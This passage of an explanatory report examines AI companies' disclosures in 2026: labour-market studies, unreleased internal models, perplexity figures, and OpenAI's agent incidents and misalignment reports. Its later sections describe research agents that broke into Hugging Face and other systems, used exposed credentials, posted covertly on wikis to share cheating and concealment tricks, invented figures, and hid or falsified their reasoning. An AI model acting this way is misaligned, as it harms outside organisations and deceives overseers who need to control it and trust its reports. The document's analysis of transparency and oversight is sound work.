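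The study also found, reassuringly, that unemployment had risen less among workers in the occupations at highest risk than among those in the group facing the least immediate change, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). OpenAI filed the study under "Global Affairs" on its website, as OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) shows. That fits Cunningham's complaint about advocacy, although a company might put any study meant for policymakers there.

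Anthropic's economists had reached a similar conclusion about unemployment a month earlier. They presented their measure as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), but found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They did report that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022. City AM's *Anthropic* notes that this result was only marginally statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it, and a company trying to avoid alarm could easily have left it out.

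The agreement on unemployment is some evidence that OpenAI's reassuring findings are correct and not just convenient, but it is limited because each company measured how people used its own chatbot. Financial Express' *Did Anthropic’s ‘AI Labour Market’ study fall short* reports that critics raised this objection to Anthropic's study and added that unemployment figures can miss slower promotion, lower pay or a lack of entry-level jobs.

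Anthropic has interests too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. If Sacks was right, Anthropic gains from alarming research much as OpenAI gains from reassuring research. However, Anthropic's head of economics wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, August 2026) that AI had not raised unemployment so far, which does not fit Sacks's accusation.

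*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, which can worry graduates looking for work. It also found that employees produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted AI. That finding can please investors, and business customers might read it as an advertisement.

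Companies can make a finding harder to hide by releasing the data behind it. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo used Anthropic's published figures on how people use Claude to compare wages across 321 occupations. They did not need Anthropic's permission to publish. In the most exposed occupations, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment, though something other than AI may have slowed wage growth in those occupations.

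OpenAI's Chatterji announced Signals, a database of how people use AI, in an interview for The Indian Express' *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*. The company later set up a programme to fund outside economists, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. They are freer than employees, but they can analyse only the data that OpenAI releases, and those who want another grant may hesitate to criticise the company.

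### How outsiders might detect a missing paper

A leaked draft is the best evidence that a company has interfered with a paper, because anyone can compare it with the published version, as Reuters did with the paper on recommendations. But researchers who expect a refusal may choose another subject, which leaves neither a draft nor a refusal as evidence.

Resignations are easier to see, and people who have left can usually speak more freely than those who stay. But resignations are harder to interpret because the person leaving may have several grievances. Gebru's email, for example, dealt as much with Google's treatment of women and Black employees as with her paper.

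Outsiders could also compare what company researchers and academics write about. If a company's economists stopped writing about job losses while university economists continued, the silence would be suspicious, as it was to Flerov when American physicists stopped writing about fission. The comparison would work best for a large laboratory with a long record of publishing. OpenAI's economics team is small and new, so one or two departures could change what it writes about even if company policy stayed the same.

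Even good evidence that a company interfered with a paper may not show why it did so. Google's edits mostly protected its reputation and legal position, and DeepMind's delay mainly protected its lead over competitors. OpenAI's case looks most like fear of alarming the public, because the dispute was about job losses. But news of job losses could also drive away OpenAI's customers or lead to regulation, and no published document shows which of these worried its managers.

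AI companies could give outsiders more information by registering each study of their products' harms with an independent body when the work starts, much as drug companies register their trials. That body could keep the register confidential and ask what had happened to studies that were never published. The register would not include studies that researchers had decided not to propose.

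## Models that companies use before the public knows of them

A developer has to run a new frontier model before it can decide whether to sell it, so at first only its own staff can use the model. During this time, outsiders may not know that the model exists. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also described models that had no release date but that their staff continued to use.

### Why developers use unreleased models

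Staff need time to find out what a model can do, provoke it into misbehaving and fix what they can. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can also help the company and its partners repair those flaws before anyone else has a similar model. And if a model can write code and run experiments, it can speed up the research that produces its successor.

Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning tasks of many steps that a model carries out largely by itself. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. It had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it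 routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. A company may keep a model to itself simply because it was an experiment, so the lack of a release does not show that anyone thought it too dangerous to sell.

Using models for research can increase how far the public is behind a company. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after its staff start using it. If research moves at a steady pace, the public is six months of progress behind. If the internal models then double that pace, the public still waits six months, but in that time the company makes as much progress as it used to make in a year.

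There is some evidence that AI has begun to help with AI research. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November it said that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. But it attributed its rapid progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. Some of this help is also available to the public. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

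### How long the public waits

Companies rarely publish the date on which their staff first used a model, so some entries in this table give the closest date available.

| Model | First use inside the company | Public announcement | Broad public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unknown; main stage of training finished about August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 | Unknown; an early form existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
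| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics-olympiad model | Unknown | By August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Withheld |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Unknown | 14 August 2026 | None planned |
| OpenAI's autumn 2026 mathematics model | By early September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Not by 6 October 2026 |

The internal dates for GPT-4 and o1, an early reasoning model, come from Redwood Research. The date for Mythos Preview is an estimate, because Redwood says only that Anthropic published test results for the model a month after its staff began using it.

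Reports differ on what OpenAI began on 28 August. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* says the company's mathematics model had been in training since that date, while Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* says the mathematics project began then. OpenAI's own account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), says the company launched the project after hearing on 1 September that other people had solved two famous problems.

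The public heard about the recent models sooner. OpenAI announced GPT-4 about seven months after finishing the main stage of its training, and o1 at least ten months after an early form existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after about a month, and OpenAI announced its mathematics model after roughly a week. But most people could pay to use GPT-4 and o1 once OpenAI had announced them. When the two later models were announced, only selected partners or company staff could use them.

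The table can include only disclosed models. If a company has been using a model secretly for a year, that model is missing, so the recent lags may look shorter than they are. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry in September because it knew that rivals might publish first. Without that competition, the public might have waited longer.

A company may already have a more capable model than the newest one it has released to the public. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A week later OpenAI revealed an internal model that it called "significantly more capable" than Astra. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published in October, OpenAI said it was working to release that model responsibly. It also gave the number of problems it had attempted, estimates of the computing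 power used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they had to trust OpenAI on these details.

Sometimes a government asks for the delay. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". The White House already knew about the model's capabilities, but the public did not.

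### What inside information is worth

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to estimate the value of the private information that employees at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic normally see. He compared joining such a company and seeing that information with having a crystal ball that told him everything he would know some number of months from now. He asked how many months ahead the crystal ball would have to look for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well.

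He guessed 2.5 months. The median answer among the company employees he asked was similar, but he had not run a proper survey and said he was not very sure of the figure.

Shlegeris thought it was most valuable to know how companies train their models to behave well and prevent misuse, including how they shape a model's character. He thought it would also help to know how managers react when they learn that a model is misbehaving. Early news of what models can do mattered less to him, because companies were by then releasing most models soon after testing them. He ranked advances in model design and training methods last. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had known about some important advances before the public did, but most of those had since become public.

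The 2.5-month figure measures how useful this information would be to Shlegeris, not how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. A company might have a model that was years ahead at designing computer chips, but the model would add little to his figure if knowing about it did not change his safety work. He also left out the advantage of using the newest models for research.

A legislator without Shlegeris's contacts would probably have to see much further into the future than he would to know as much as a company insider. Employees also have to wait for news of other companies, and their own employer may keep some projects from them. Shlegeris guessed that a technical employee's knowledge closes more than half the gap between what someone like him knows and what the company's chief executive knows.

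Shlegeris expected employees' advantage to shrink at first, because competition was forcing companies to release models quickly. But if one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead, it could keep its best models to itself. Knowing something two months early would also matter more when progress was faster. He worried that the public might then be able to give its views only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

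### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic privately warned government officials about Mythos before announcing the model, according to NDTV, which was relaying an Axios newsletter. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, so outside researchers had some idea of what it could do. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the model was "extremely autonomous" and had the skills of an advanced security researcher. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) adds that it could find tens of thousands of software flaws that even the best human specialist would struggle to spot. It could also write exploits,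 the programs attackers use to take advantage of such flaws.

Outsiders could not repeat the tests without access to the model. Anthropic's best evidence was the list of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which the company could not safely publish while the software was still vulnerable. Admiral Inman had faced a similar problem with the list of codes that the NSA could break. Anthropic's position was easier, because a software maker could confirm a flaw in its own product, and Anthropic could safely publish the details once the maker had fixed it.

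Outsiders could check only the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already found. The claim that it could find tens of thousands of them was partly a prediction. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said there was real evidence this time, unlike in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, but that hardly any human could review it. Anthropic's partners could try the model, but Anthropic had chosen them and could presumably end their access.

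*Particularly dangerous* (Kutuzov, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source as saying that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the limits on access. Kutuzov also asks whether the warnings were publicity ahead of the two companies' planned share sales, though investors might worry about a company that cannot sell its best product.

### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources said researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models, which were difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

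The sources said that in reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at finding ways to earn their rewards by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it to catch dangerous plans. But the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it.

Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so cost it money, and it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives to the accusation about profits.

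With more than two dozen sources, the account is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But Mills does not say how many worked at each company, how many had used the models themselves, or what share of the staff "many employees" refers to. Worried people may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The article names no model that hid its reasoning and gives no figure for how often this happened, so a reader cannot tell whether it happened once in a contrived test or every day.

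People have expressed similar worries under their own names. Infobae (2026) reported that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories, who included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, did not ask for an immediate pause. On 18 November, six days before Mills's article, OpenAI said that it now held models back when it needed more time and required stronger evidence during training that they behaved as intended. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

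This makes it believable that many employees are worried. It is weaker evidence that models have deceived the people watching them, because only the companies can examine the records of those tests. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models.

### Pachocki's figures on OpenAI's training

Two days before Mills's article, Pachocki published measurements that included OpenAI's unreleased work. The measurements describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

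Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure how well it predicts, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it had assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

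Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of either mean better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to the Hindustan Times. The perplexities below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

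| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

OpenAI says it saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more at the next level but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. If he is right, even people with access to an unreleased model may not know everything it can do.

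Zvi points out that the graph shows a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. This gives some support to the claim by Mills's sources that the unreleased models were much more powerful than the public ones.

Perplexity does not show how much more powerful the unreleased models are. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier, but the two had nearly the same log-perplexity. Most of the improvement came after pretraining, when OpenAI taught its models to reason through problems. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not capture this improvement, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He also wrote that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is impossible to predict. A small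 improvement near that limit might bring a large gain in ability.

The figures are also hard to verify. OpenAI admits that its sample was small, and Toby Ord, a researcher whom Zvi cites, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. An outsider would need the sample and the base models to settle this.

Comparing companies' models is difficult because each company trains on different data and may divide text into tokens differently. People could compare Microsoft's MAI-2 Base with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's sample and used the same tokens. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the result for OpenAI's model. The comparison did not verify OpenAI's own numbers.

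Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. He noted that American securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so, because the company had just sold shares to the public and the law restricted what it could say until 14 December. If it published such a figure, investors could also ask why it had left the figure out of the document it filed before the sale. Securities law may therefore give a company another reason to withhold safety information from the public.

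Pachocki published the numbers to support his proposal for a limit, based partly on perplexity, that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. He expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable as models improve, and has warned that AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The limit would apply during training, whether or not the company ever sold the model.

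### Whether withholding a model protects the public

Withholding a model protects people from some kinds of misuse. A criminal without access to Mythos Preview cannot use it to break into a hospital's computers, and software makers gain time to repair the flaws the model has found. This protection ends when another developer releases a similar model or somebody steals the original.

Withholding a model from the public does much less to prevent harm that the model causes without anyone asking it to, because the company is already running the model. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an unreleased internal system had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

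Internal models may also influence later models, because they write code and generate data for Anthropic's researchers. An unnoticed mistake could affect a model that the company later sells. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that a security failure in one generation of internal models could spread to later generations.

An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of this to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Withholding a model that can write exploits is still useful, because giving it to millions of people would add a danger that internal use does not create. But customers and independent researchers would have found some of the model's faults, so a company that withholds it needs to find other people to test it.

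Some of Mills's sources favoured a compromise: companies would sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics and keep the full models to themselves. Business Today reports a warning that testing and using such models internally would still carry risks. Pachocki's proposal addresses those risks more directly. He wants developers, before they first use a powerful model, to agree on how to test it and to have people look for flaws in the argument that it is safe. Checks that began only at release would never have applied to Anthropic's Model 2.

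## The 2026 security incidents: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing got into outside computer systems without permission. In the best-documented case, staff at the website Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In May, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. It meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Other agents began to read and leave notes there, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

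Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to the message board, and they traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

In early July the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and on 6 July they reported the flaw involved to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the next day. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

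OpenAI staff had therefore seen parts of the problem three times before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company later admitted that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI compare evidence

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

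Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It suggested that the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its restrictions, or used a freely available model that had none. It did not raise the possibility that an AI company had lost control of its own test.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

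OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July. It had made the connection nine days after the break-in began and published it one day later. Publishing within a day was quick, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret, because Hugging Face already had the server's name and might soon have identified OpenAI without help.

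The disclosure lag is much longer if it is counted from late May, when a team noticed the agents. From 26 May, the public waited 56 days to learn that OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions, and 92 days to learn that staff had seen early signs. The one-day figure measures how fast OpenAI acted once the right people understood what had happened, and leaves out the weeks in which warnings failed to reach them. A company can therefore honestly report a short lag even if its staff do not pass on warnings.

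### Five weeks of partial accounts

OpenAI published its full report 36 days after admitting responsibility. Until then, details came out a few at a time, often from other people. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions by saying that the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records that independent researchers could study (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI replied that it planned to publish a technical report in the coming weeks.

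On 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, told Reuters that the agents had also hacked one of Modal's customers. He confirmed this to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI's report dates that intrusion to 9 July, 19 days before he told Reuters. On 5 August OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents had attacked the company's own systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

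OpenAI had a fair reason to delay a full account, because its investigators were still working out what thousands of agents had done and a hasty report could have been wrong. It was also asking the US government to approve the public release of its most powerful model, which gave it a commercial reason to limit bad news. Neither reason explains why OpenAI could not have said in July that staff had noticed something in May, unless it had not yet learned this.

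The report of 26 August was frank about several failures, including the decision not to stop the test in June. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What METR could check

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

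The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded late May, when its team first noticed the agents, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check it, so the public has only OpenAI's word for when its staff noticed the warnings and what they did about them.

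OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR was allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and said that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted it.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics of this arrangement. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that METR had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because the company had full control over its access. METR partly agrees. Its report says the investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

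OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR also found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI describes this mistaken belief in its shorter account too. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

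METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them.

### Activity that OpenAI's report did not fully describe

OpenAI's report described earlier activity involving Hugging Face. It said that on 13 May an agent had used somebody's exposed access token to look for a file there, and that on 26 May other agents had used six more tokens.

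In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence of earlier activity. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), which relays a Reuters article, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought the agents were probably looking for ways to break in, but found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in May.

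The public learned of the activity by 16 September, 126 days after it began and 21 days after OpenAI published its report. OpenAI may have missed the activity or thought it too minor to describe. METR could not have determined which, because May was outside the dates it could investigate.

### The German wiki

OpenAI did not disclose the activity of another group of agents until journalists wrote about it. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reported that the agents had used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board. They had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE,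 2026).

Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

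OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It had already said that the wiki did not belong in that report because it was unrelated to Hugging Face. It added that the behaviour resembled cases it had made public, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases.

The lack of a standard is a reasonable excuse for not volunteering the information, but Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI did send an incident report about the wiki to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

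Once outsiders knew what to look for, they found more cases. On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, cited six sets of independent investigators who had found agents using other websites in the same way. The journalists called this behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had been active before and after the period in his first report. If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki when its officials learned of it, outsiders could have started looking weeks earlier.

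### Other companies, and the lags compared

OpenAI's agents also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. At a hearing on 6 October, it said its response had not been good enough.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into outside systems in incidents going back to April. Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May.

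| Event | When the company knew | When a victim or government heard | When the public heard | Lag in days | Who forced or prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: early signs, May | Late May (one team) | – | 26 August | About 92 | Followed the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July | 1 | Hugging Face, which had announced the attack on 16 July |
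| OpenAI: German wiki, from May | Weeks before 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Several weeks | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | By 6 October | 10 to 40 to tell the government | – |
| Anthropic: outside systems, from April | – | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 after the first event | Came nine days after OpenAI's disclosure |
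| Google: May incident | – | – | September | 93 to 152 after the event | Press report |

The Anthropic and Google figures count from the event, so they include any time before the company noticed and are not directly comparable with the one day for Hugging Face. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI messaged the government 84 days after the event. OpenAI learned of the event in August, so between 44 of those days (if it learned on 1 August) and 74 (if it learned on 31 August) passed before it knew.

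OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had already announced, faster than it disclosed the wiki edits. Nobody outside OpenAI had connected the edits to the company until late August, and OpenAI said nothing about them until Reuters published the story. These two cases don't prove that outside pressure led to the faster disclosure, because the Hugging Face attack was also much more serious.

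### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for publishing "misalignment reports" about models acting in ways that people did not intend. OpenAI described the scheme and published six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI had promised such rules the day after the Reuters article on the wiki.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in a new model's system card. It now promises to publish sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. Each report is supposed to cover what happened, whether it did any harm and how OpenAI found out.

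In one of the first six reports, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county found somebody's exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Another model had the right answer to a question about lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Not all of the reports were new. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* points out that OpenAI's employees had already described agents using the company's software server as a message board.

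Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered the incidents, which makes it possible to calculate some of the lags.

| Incident | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model adds unrelated instructions to its own notes | 9 August | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tells itself to hide mistakes | 9 July | 69 |
| Model uses an exposed key and invents earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
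| Model uploads an answer so that it can cite it | 25 May | 114 |

The earnings incident happened on 15 May, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, so OpenAI took ten days to notice it and another 114 to tell the public. These delays predate the scheme, so a fairer test would be how long OpenAI takes to publish incidents it discovered after 16 September. It has since disclosed the configuration error that led it to pause some training from 20 September.

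Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for publication, but the company's technical staff decide whether to publish it. They understand the models, but they also work for the company that a report might embarrass. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the published cases as a guide to how often models misbehave. To judge the selection, outsiders would need to know how many cases employees had flagged and why the staff had rejected some.

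One of the reports does include a rate. OpenAI's monitoring during training found that 2.15% of the notes it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions the model had written to itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. This suggests a large improvement, though some of the fall could be because the monitors missed more cases, since OpenAI has also said that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

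Even so, a report on one incident can help outsiders more than a general warning. Someone who reads that agents left messages on a wiki can search other wikis for similar ones. The Next Web argued that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk, such as Astra sometimes evading oversight, while withholding specific instances.

### Whether outsiders could have found out

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for reporting that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but wrote that people outside those companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

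He was partly wrong about discovery. Hugging Face found the break-in itself, and outside researchers found the wiki and the activity of 13 May. In each case the agents had left traces on somebody else's computers. But nothing outside OpenAI showed that one of its teams had noticed the agents in late May, or that on-call staff had let a test continue in June.

Holz's argument about verification is stronger. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers but could not identify the model behind them. Von Arx and Byrd had strong but circumstantial evidence about the wiki. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft computers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site. Only OpenAI could confirm that the agents were its own. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test that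 led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released the main model and has locked away its weights.

This dependence on the company's word also fed suspicion that it was exaggerating, since a story about very capable agents could impress investors. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI recunoaște că inginerii săi au ignorat semne de avertizare*, relaying The Guardian, reports that some security experts doubted the Hugging Face attack had happened exactly as OpenAI described, and some suggested that announcing it was a publicity stunt before the company sold shares to the public.

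OpenAI is unlikely to have staged the attack or revealed it only for publicity. Hugging Face announced it first, from its own evidence, and the two companies then found that they were holding the same stolen credentials. The disclosure also created problems for OpenAI, which delayed Astra and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general as part of an investigation into its safeguards. If OpenAI had only wanted attention for its agents' abilities, it could have announced the wiki incident too.

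OpenAI could still benefit from how it told the story. Simon Willison accepted OpenAI's facts but rejected talk of an AI rebellion. He thought the facts showed a badly isolated experiment and the risks of autonomous agents. OpenAI's report supports much of his reading, since it describes shared passwords, unheeded warnings and a test that staff chose not to stop.

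## OpenAI's withheld Yang–Mills proof

A mathematical proof should be easier for outsiders to check than a security incident, because anyone with the whole argument can go through it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, but the public did not get the 1,147-page text until 25 November.

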